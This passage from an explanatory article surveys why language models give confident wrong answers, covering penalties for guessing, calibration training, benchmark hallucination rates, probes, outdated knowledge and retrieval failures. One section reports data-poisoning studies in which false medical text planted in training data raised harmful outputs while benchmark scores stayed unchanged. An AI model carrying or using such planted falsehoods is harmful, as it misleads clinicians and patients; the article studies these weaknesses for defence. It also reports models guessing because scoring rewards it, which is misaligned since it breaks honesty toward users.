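which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and should decline. With a 95% chance it would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, and should answer. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip). At t = 0 it disappears, which brings back ordinary marking.

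The American SAT once penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests that developers compete on to do the same, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the rest. They want the penalty stated because the right amount of caution depends on how heavily errors are penalized, and without that information no model can be best for everyone. A stated penalty also lets an auditor test a model without access to its probabilities, by asking the same questions at several values of t and checking whether the model declines more often and makes fewer errors as t rises.

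The paper concedes that its scheme treats all errors alike, so it would penalise a tenfold overdose no more than a slightly wrong dose. It also notes that a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, since the old marking still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. The mathematics of the incentive is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of today's guessing the incentive explains, because developers also train models on human preferences and other goals. Training experiments do show, however, that changing the reward changes how models behave.

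### Training a model to admit doubt

The training method in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* makes honesty the best policy for a model that states its confidence. The model answers and gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. It receives a reward of 2c − c² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2c − c²) − (1 − q)c² = 2qc − c²

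which is highest when c equals q. With a true chance of 80%, for instance, stating 80% earns 0.64 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.60 and stating 50% earns 0.55.

Training barely changed accuracy, which rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, but it cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. A 70% confidence threshold would therefore withhold nearly all of the trained model's errors, but also some correct answers, because training lowered its confidence in those too.

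The same paper tests a second design, in which the model writes a marker for uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and scores 0 with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% with training. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain is probably due to formatting, because the untrained model ended with the required answer line only 59% of the time and the trained one almost always did. Software can also search for evidence when the marker appears.

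In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) first estimate what the model knows by asking it each training question six times. If at least one answer matches the answer key, they count the fact as known. If the six answers have a semantic entropy of zero, they count the model as "honest". These two tests sort the questions into four states. The prompt describes the state in words because the researchers think that raw numbers mean little to the model. The reward then depends on both the state and whether the answer is right. In use, a separately trained model predicts the state from the question alone, so repeated sampling isn't needed.

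With Llama 3 8B, the full system answered 74% of the known questions correctly. Dong and colleagues also report "truthfulness", the share of all questions that the system either knew and answered correctly or did not know and declined. This was 46% on the kinds of question used in training and 34% on a new set. The system's final step corrects answers with Wikipedia passages, so these results did not come from the model's own knowledge alone. The definition of honesty is also questionable, because a model that gives the same wrong answer six times counts as "honest".

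### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that compares AI models, measures knowledge and guessing separately. It covers health, law, science and engineering, business, the humanities and software. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains, it has 3,000 questions with open answers, and the models work without tools, so the test is closed-book. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" is

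wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

In other words, it is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer.

This rate varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. In October it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November it was 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra.

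A model can have a low rate without knowing more, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. Argon has a lower rate than Carbon, but its accuracy is also ten points lower. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate of all, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it got wrong or declined, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 10 out of 30, or 33%. Selective risk falls from 17% to 12.5%, which better reflects the improvement.

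Developers can also change the rate without adding much knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in September that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The rate also depends on which questions are asked. Argon's rate was 15% on the older version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It dropped to 4% on the October version, for which Artificial Analysis had removed easy questions, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed between the two versions.

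The test also produces a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. The best models scored only slightly above 0 when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, and by October 2026 Carbon scored 54. The table below gives published figures for three models, except for Opus's accuracy, which is calculated from its rate and net score. The selective risk and the last column are also calculated, ignoring partial answers. The last column shows the score if each wrong answer lost 9 points, as it would at t = 0.9.

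| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Selective risk | Net score | Score with a 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 21% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 7% | 54 | about 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 4% | 46 | about 29 |

Opus has the highest accuracy, Carbon the highest net score, and Argon the highest score under the heavy penalty. The heavy-penalty score is a little unfair to Opus, which might have declined more questions if the instructions had stated a 9-point penalty. Still, a hospital choosing a model for unsupervised closed-book answers would do better to compare heavy-penalty scores than accuracy.

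Incentives have begun to shift in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. In the overall ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of a model's score and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Under those weights, a model with Argon's results gains from guessing only when its chance of being right is above about 50%. This is much better than rewarding every guess, but a doctor would require far more certainty before choosing a dose.

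## What happens when the model is confident and wrong?

A confidence threshold can stop only wrong answers that score below it. Suppose a model has learned the wrong row of the metformin table, and a hospital's software queries the model ten times for the maximum daily dose at an eGFR of 38. The model answers "2000 mg" every time. Because all ten answers agree, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if the model had given the right answer, 1000 mg, ten times. The software would therefore show the doctor the wrong dose just as it would show the right one.

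Ten samples can all give the same wrong dose even if the model doesn't give it every time. If the model gives that dose 98% of the time, the probability that all ten do is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

The difficulty extends to every internal signal. A signal depends on the model's weights and the question, but whether the answer is true also depends on the world. If a regulator changes a dosing rule, a right answer becomes wrong while the signal stays the same. An internal signal therefore measures which answer the weights favour, and a wrong answer that they strongly favour looks like a right one. Signals still work on average, because a model that lacks a fact often gives varying answers when asked repeatedly, but this doesn't help when it gives the same wrong answer each time.

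Sebastian Farquhar, one of semantic entropy's inventors, acknowledges in the University of Oxford press release *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* that confident and systematic failures are the most dangerous ones.

### How often errors repeat

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues inferred that arbitrary errors were a main category of mistakes, because semantic entropy, which detects only arbitrary errors, had beaten a probe that could detect other kinds as well. Arbitrary errors may make up a smaller share of mistakes as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put trivia and school science questions to nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Whenever a model was wrong, they drew 15 more samples, and they called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as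 the original answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than small models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

The table gives the range of AUROC figures that Tan and colleagues found for four models on the two sets of questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
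| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Own judgement, P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy is almost true by definition, because Tan and colleagues picked errors where all the samples agreed, so hardly any right answer could have a lower entropy. The other rows are more informative. Token probability also falls close to chance, while probes lose between 0.06 and 0.18 but remain useful. Tan and colleagues leave the causes open, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. The cause matters because it determines whether the model contains the right answer at all.

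### False text in the training data

A model can learn a false statement as readily as a true one, even if no attacker planted it in the training data. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, points out that language models rely heavily on training data that nobody has verified. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), which offers a theory of why models guess, assumes the training text has no errors, but notes that errors would probably raise the rate of hallucination.

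Oermann's team, in a study by Alber, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, measured the effects of data poisoning, the deliberate contamination of training data. The team implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the false information made up 0.001% of the dataset. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

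Benchmarks probably missed the damage because they sample knowledge broadly. If two questions in a thousand touch the poisoned topic, a model that gets both wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points. A multiple-choice benchmark also doesn't measure what a model would add unprompted in free text. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) likewise reports that models trained on false medical advice roughly kept their scores on medical benchmarks.

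Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful responses by checking output against a biomedical knowledge graph, an outside database of established relations, for instance between a drug and the conditions it treats. Software can compare the relations stated in an answer with those in the graph and flag any that do not match. The check had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of flags that are justified, so these figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. A graph has its own gaps and errors, but unlike the model's confidence, they do not come from the poisoned text. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores alone cannot be the main safety signal and that health systems should check outputs against biomedical knowledge bases.

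An auditor who asks related questions and looks for contradictions may not expose a planted falsehood either. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, found that a false medical fact placed in a model spread to related statements and that the model used it in its reasoning. The auditor could therefore get wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

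### Knowledge that has expired

Training text that was accurate when written can also be wrong by the time someone asks about it. In spring 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland gave eight of their final exams to o3, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, and graded it on the same curve as their students. It earned three A+s, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). Its lowest grade was a B in administrative law.

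For forty years, American judges followed the *Chevron* doctrine, deferring to government agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, as Stanford Law School's *Lessons from the End of Chevron* describes. o3's training data did not include the decision, so the model had no information that *Chevron* had been overruled. The professors repeated this explanation for the low grade a year later, in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

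The professors reported grades, not confidence scores, but a confident answer would not be surprising, because forty years of legal writing had treated *Chevron* as good law. Cleaning the training data would not have helped, since those texts were accurate when they appeared. Newer training data would fix this error, but a later ruling could create another. A developer could train the model to warn that the law changes, but without the new ruling the model has no way to identify which rules have lapsed, so it would have to attach the warning to correct answers too. For their next experiment, the professors planned to give the model any relevant new cases, a remedy based on retrieval.

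### Gaps that a familiar association fills

When a model lacks a fact, it may answer from a popular misconception or a strong association, as confidently as if it had learned the answer correctly. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name appears so often near "Chicago" in training text that a model may give Chicago as his birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of error an associated hallucination.

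Researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. To see whether a wrong answer depended on what the model had learned about the subject, they blocked its attention to the subject's name and measured how far the probabilities for the next token shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as associated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others.

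The best probe on Llama separated the other errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. For token probability, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.49. According to Cheang and colleagues, activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which it does in both right answers and associated errors. Some of the similarity between the two comes from their sorting rule, which selects errors that depend heavily on the subject. However, they saw the same pattern when they disturbed the activations at the subject's name and at the end of the sentence, which the rule did not use.

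These errors are also more common on well-known subjects. Associated errors made up 1% of Llama's answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 14% about those with the most, while other errors fell from 94% to 34%. Associated errors therefore rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. A rule that accepts the model's answers on familiar topics would let many of them through.

Training the model to decline did little to prevent associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 errors of the other type, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 right answers to preserve. Llama then declined 82% of new errors of the same type but only 28% of associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly, so it was no more likely to decline an associated error than a right answer. Even after training on associated errors themselves, it declined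 only 33% of them.

### Errors on facts that the model knows

A model can also answer a question correctly under one prompt but give a wrong answer with high confidence under another. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure to isolate such errors. They showed a model three solved examples and asked it a question six times. The model chose the most probable token at every step in one run and sampled with some randomness in the other five. They counted the fact as known only if all six answers exactly matched the reference. Then they asked the question again with a different introduction. One version imitated a child who wanted help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test.

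They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers on known facts scored above the threshold. For example, a version of Llama had correctly said that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, but under the child's prompt it answered hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98.

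Mistral's high-certainty errors on trivia overlapped across the two introductions more than chance would explain, at 28% compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of its errors of the same size. Training models to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. About a fifth of the basic Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

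The error count probably includes some correct answers. Of the six examples printed in the paper, two are defensible. One model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is correct for the 2018 series, but the reference answer was June Lockhart, from the 1960s original. Another gave "species richness" as the term for the number of species in an area, which is standard usage. The follow-up study *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found only one that exact matching had misjudged, so correcting such mistakes is unlikely to make the effect disappear.

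*HACK* used the same six-answer test but added more natural prompts, some of which simply told the model to be accurate. To test whether the labels "known" and "unknown" were meaningful, the researchers used a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers, then added it to the model's activations while it answered. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should help only when the model already has the right one. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones. This difference supports the labels, though most errors on known facts remained.

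The models in *HACK* gave wrong answers on about 4% to 14% of the facts they knew, depending on the model, prompt and question set. Of these errors, 9% to 43% were high-certainty. For Mistral under the natural prompts, with certainty measured by token probability, multiplying the two rates gives high-certainty errors on about 1% of known facts in one question set and 4% in the other. At 1%, a service that handled a thousand questions a day that the model could answer correctly would give about ten confident wrong answers.

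Mitigation methods worked less well on high-certainty errors than their overall scores suggested. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, a substantial share of these errors remained when the model declined to answer based on sampling, entropy or token probability, and sampling was the least effective. In *HACK*, probes caught the most high-certainty errors, followed by certainty thresholds and then special prompts, including one that asked the model to reflect on its answer. Adding more high-certainty errors to the probe's training data improved it by 1% to 5%.

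Both papers deliberately exclude instances where a model has firmly learned a false answer, so their better results for probes do not apply to poisoned text or overruled court cases.

### Can activations reveal the truth?

A model's activations may hold the right answer even when its output is wrong, and the evidence supports this for errors on known facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but when they had to reply at once, they could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of the facts. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that models had missed, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. Giving a model time to reason is therefore a useful self-contained remedy for errors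 on encoded facts. The test included only facts that do not change, so its results do not extend to expired rules.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined the activations of open models with up to 14 billion parameters in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. In a substantial share of failures, the middle layers gave more support to the first token of the right answer than to the first tokens of up to eight answers to similar questions, but the model wrote something else. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the final layer's support for the right token to the level typical of successful answers, most of the models chose it in the majority of failures.

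This is good evidence about where some errors arise, but it does not provide a way to correct them. Most of the full answers were still wrong after the first token changed. The experiment also required knowing the right answer in advance, to identify which token to look for and which to strengthen, so a doctor who doesn't already know the answer could not use the method.

The reply is weaker for associated errors. An AUROC of 0.69 means that the activations contain some information about truth, but far too little for choosing a dose. When the training text is poisoned or mistaken, whether a probe can detect the error depends largely on what else the model has learned. Alber and colleagues left 99.999% of their training data untouched, so the model's weights may still encode the true facts alongside the false ones, and a probe might find them. A probe can't do this if the model has learned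 only the false version.

Activations cannot help with a change that came after training. o3's weights, for example, could not contain a ruling that was absent from its training data. The metformin rules are a less obvious case, since a recent model has probably learned both the old and the new ones. A probe might show that the model has learned both, but not which is in force today. An engineer could train the probe on labels that follow the current rule, but the correction would then come from the labels, and giving the model the rule itself would be simpler.

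### A second model as checker

If two models make different mistakes, one can sometimes catch the other's. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. *HACK* found similarly little overlap. Of the known facts that at least one of two models got wrong, both were wrong on 9% to 16%.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector. They fed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores:

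score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that worked best on a separate set of questions. For probes tested on an unfamiliar question set, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Larger checkers helped more. On science answers by Qwen2.5 7B, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to about 0.84, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the checker, the best λ was 1, so the activations of the model that wrote the answer added nothing.

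A second model is most useful for catching errors specific to the first, such as a bad response to a particular prompt, and much less useful when both were trained on the same mistaken or outdated text. The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models, and both studies used general-knowledge or school-level questions, whose answers are common in training data and seldom change. Two models trained before June 2024 would both treat *Chevron* as good law, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look more reliable. Catching that error requires a source written after *Chevron* was overruled, though a wrong or outdated document can also cause a confident error.

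## How does retrieval ground an answer, and where does it fail?

Retrieval can give a model a ruling or a dosing table that it never learned. The answer will be right only if the collection holds the correct document, the software finds the relevant part, and the model reads that part correctly. The answer to the diabetes clinic's metformin question (the maximum daily dose at an eGFR of 38) can go wrong at any of these steps.

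### Preparing the documents

If a hospital pharmacist loads a few thousand drug labels and guidelines into a RAG system, the software can return only what this collection holds. The current metformin label may be missing, or some documents may be out of date, such as the old NHS page, an overruled case or a retracted paper. If the system searches the open web, someone can also plant a page that is worded like the questions doctors ask and gives a false limit of 3000 mg. Pages written without malice can also cause bad answers. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, recall that Google's AI summaries once advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned jokes or mistakes.

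The software next splits each document into passages, usually called chunks. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a test built on the wiki for the video game Minecraft, split 2,642 pages at line breaks into 11,612 chunks of about 1,500 characters. A split in the wrong place can separate a dosing table from the heading that limits it to prolonged-release tablets. A search for ordinary metformin could then return the wrong table, and nothing in the chunk would reveal the mistake. Developers can reduce this risk by attaching the document's title, date and country to every chunk.

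Finally, the software builds an index. For keyword search, the index lists the chunks that contain each word. For embedding search, a neural network converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents the chunk's meaning.

### Finding the right passage

BM25, the usual formula for keyword search, ranks chunks higher when they contain the question's rarer words, such as "metformin". It fails when the document uses different words for the same thing, so a search for "eGFR" will miss a passage that says only "glomerular filtration rate".

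Embedding search can match the two phrases, because texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. The software converts the question into an embedding q and compares it with each chunk's embedding d by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The score is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If each embedding had only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 against a dosing passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 against a passage on tablet storage at (−0.6, 0.8).

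A high score means that a passage resembles the question, but the passage may not answer it. For example, a passage on metformin and liver disease may score well for a question about metformin and kidney disease. Magesh and colleagues point out that a good legal answer may need sources from several times and places, and that a novel question may have no document that settles it.

Embedding search also has a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a collection of n documents from which a search might need to return any possible set of k. They proved that each embedding must then contain at least

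ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

numbers, where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets and 2γ is the smallest acceptable gap in score between wanted and unwanted documents. For sets of 100 from a million documents, with γ at 0.1, the minimum is 425. Many web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000 numbers per embedding, and Weller and colleagues expect practical needs to be several times the minimum.

Real embedding models fail well before they reach the formula's limit. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. BM25 scored almost perfectly until the researchers replaced words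 in the documents with synonyms, which cut its score by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. The test is deliberately extreme, since nearly every pair of those 46 documents is the answer to some question. Few hospitals would need to retrieve so many different combinations, but the results show why developers often run keyword and embedding search together.

Reciprocal rank fusion is a common way to merge the two lists of results. Each chunk receives 1/(60 + rank) points from each list, so a chunk ranked first in one list and fifth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/65, or about 0.032. With this method, Thakur and colleagues retrieved the chunk behind a question in the top five results 91% of the time. For the other 9% of questions, the model had to answer without that chunk even though it was in the collection.

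### From search results to a written answer

Many systems then rerank the results with a slower model that reads the question together with each passage and puts the most relevant passages first. Weller and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reranker by giving it all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in a single prompt, and it matched every question to the right documents. Reading millions of documents this way would take too much computation, so rerankers usually work on a shortlist and cannot recover a passage that the search missed.

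The software places the top passages in the prompt, with the question and an instruction to use them. Including more passages makes it more likely that the right one is there, but also gives the model more text to confuse it with. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the correct one, Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 94% to 84% and GPT-4o's from 94% to 92%. Length alone can also hurt performance, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues in which 18 models did worse as their input grew. Models also often make poorer use of text in the middle of a long prompt. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) attributes much of this weakness to difficulty finding the relevant text. Once they had found it, some models reasoned roughly equally well regardless of its position.

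The model then writes its answer, and may misread even a short, correct passage. In the tests of Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o received the right document and still got 14% of drug-dose questions wrong, compared with 3% of news questions. A page about a drug often lists different doses for different uses, which makes it easy to copy the wrong figure. (GPT-4o also wrote the questions and reference answers, so some of these errors may be theirs.)

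The software can attach citations by numbering the passages and instructing the model to put a number after each claim, or by matching claims to passages after the model writes its answer. Either way, the cited passage may not support the claim.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

A search nearly always returns something, even when the collection has no answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. A passage saying that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. By the same test, "reduce the dose in moderate kidney impairment" is relevant to the metformin question but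 insufficient. The old NHS page is wrong but sufficient, because the definition requires only that the passages yield a plausible answer.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label passages as sufficient or not, after checking that it agreed with people on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma on three sets of questions. In one set, which requires combining several facts, 55% of questions came with insufficient passages.

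When the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, but they still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. Some of the correct answers came from the models' training, some relied on one missing link that the passages supplied, and some were lucky guesses between two options. Declining whenever the passages are insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, which produced a 2% to 10% increase in the share of the model's answers that were correct.

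They also found that models declined to answer less often when they were given retrieved passages. The rate fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suggest this is because any passage may raise a model's confidence. But part of the drop is an improvement, because these questions had answers and retrieval often supplied them.

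Thakur and colleagues used 27 more recent models to separate the good part of this effect from the bad. They froze their copy of the Minecraft wiki at 31 March 2025, then wrote 700 questions answerable from that copy and 300 about things documented only on pages created later, such as the protection a horse gets from copper armor. The table gives averages over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

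| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model admits that it lacks the answer (unanswerable questions) | 17% | 56% | 46% |
| Accuracy (answerable questions) | 24% | 69% | 69% |

One search therefore made models much more likely to notice a gap, but they still missed it 44% of the time. Some invented a number, and others denied that the item existed. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and gives no protection, but the item exists and gives 4 points. The equivalent in a hospital would be telling a doctor that a newly approved drug doesn't exist. A doctor holding the packet would notice the error, but a program using the answer as one step in a longer task might not.

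Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often models declined questions they could not answer. Training can make a model decline these questions more often, but it can also make the model decline answerable ones. One small model trained this way declined 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% for its base model, but attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that a large general-purpose Qwen model also declined 12% of the time when it had enough information.

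It is hard to tell from a finished answer whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested four methods that try to do this, using questions about invented news that no model could answer from memory. The methods ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones only 50% to 52% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. The paper argues for checking the passages before the model writes its answer.

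For many real questions, the retrieved passages contain only part of the answer. A doctor might ask for both the maximum dose and the date of the latest change to the label, and the passages might give only the dose. The right reply would give the dose and decline to give the date. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), earlier tests of insufficient evidence score one answer per question, so they do not measure whether a model can answer one part and decline the other.

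### Searching more than once

An agentic system lets the model decide what to search for next. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, describe repeated retrieval as a loop. Leaving out the step in which the system decides whether to search at all, round t is

query: qₜ = G(x, yₜ₋₁)
documents: dₜ = R(qₜ)
new draft: yₜ = F(x, yₜ₋₁, dₜ)

where x is the user's question and y is the draft answer. G writes a query from the question and the previous draft, R runs the search, and F revises the draft. For metformin, the first round might find a guideline, the second the current label, and the third the date of the latest change.

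Because each query depends on the previous draft, a mistake can affect every later search. Thakur and colleagues describe a question about the "Sulfur Cube", a creature missing from the frozen wiki. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer. After further searches, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and based an answer on it. Extra rounds lowered the rate of admitting ignorance in 30 of the 40 combinations and hardly changed accuracy. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the new queries from that of the additional text, though retrieving ten chunks in a single search also lowered the rate.

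Agents can also look in the wrong place from the start. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorted the failures of search agents by stage. On BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web, about 78% of failures came from poor exploration, before the agent had found a reliable direction for its search, though the proportion varied between tests. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), where agents look for papers that could inspire a new research project, about half of the right papers never appeared in any search, and the agents dropped some of those they did find.

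More searching does not indicate a better answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that the most accurate agent it tested, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33. The weaker agent may have kept searching because it hadn't found what it needed, so searching less would not necessarily have helped it.

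An agent can search at length and still report outdated information. In *AlphaEval* (2026), an agent that had to report a company's Series F funding round gave figures from the earlier Series D, without warning that they might be out of date.

### Databases and calculators

Some tools return a result instead of a passage. The model writes a structured request, ordinary software runs it, and the output goes back into the prompt. A database might return a single field, "1000 mg a day", from the row for metformin tablets at an eGFR of 30 to 44. The model has no paragraph to misread, and an auditor can repeat the request and should get the same output.

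Here the errors tend to come from what the model enters. Suppose the clinic's patient is an 80-year-old woman with a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. A calculator using the 2021 CKD-EPI formula, a standard way to estimate kidney function, returns an eGFR of 38. If the model enters "male" by mistake, the calculator returns 51. The arithmetic is correct, but at an eGFR of 51 the label allows 2000 mg, twice her limit.

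An empty result is also easy to misinterpret. If the model misspells a drug's name when it queries a database of interactions, the database will return nothing, and the model may tell the doctor that the drug has no interactions. Anyone who checked a record of the request would see either mistake. Databases, like documents, can also be out of date.

### When a passage contradicts the model

A clear passage can still cause difficulty when it conflicts with the model's latent knowledge. Wu and colleagues studied these conflicts with 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document that contained the answer.

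The researchers also altered the documents. They multiplied doses, records and numbers in news stories by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names and places with versions that ranged from plausible to comical. The table shows how GPT-4o responded to changes in the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg.

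| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No document | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The true document corrected GPT-4o's mistake, but a document with a dose of 45 mg, which is 50% too high, also changed its answer. GPT-4o did not follow documents with more extreme values. It also did not follow one that gave 12 mg, even though 12 mg is closer to its first answer than 45 mg is. Over the whole test, however, models followed a document less often the further its value was from their first answer.

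The next table covers only cases in which either the model's first answer or the document was right, but not both.

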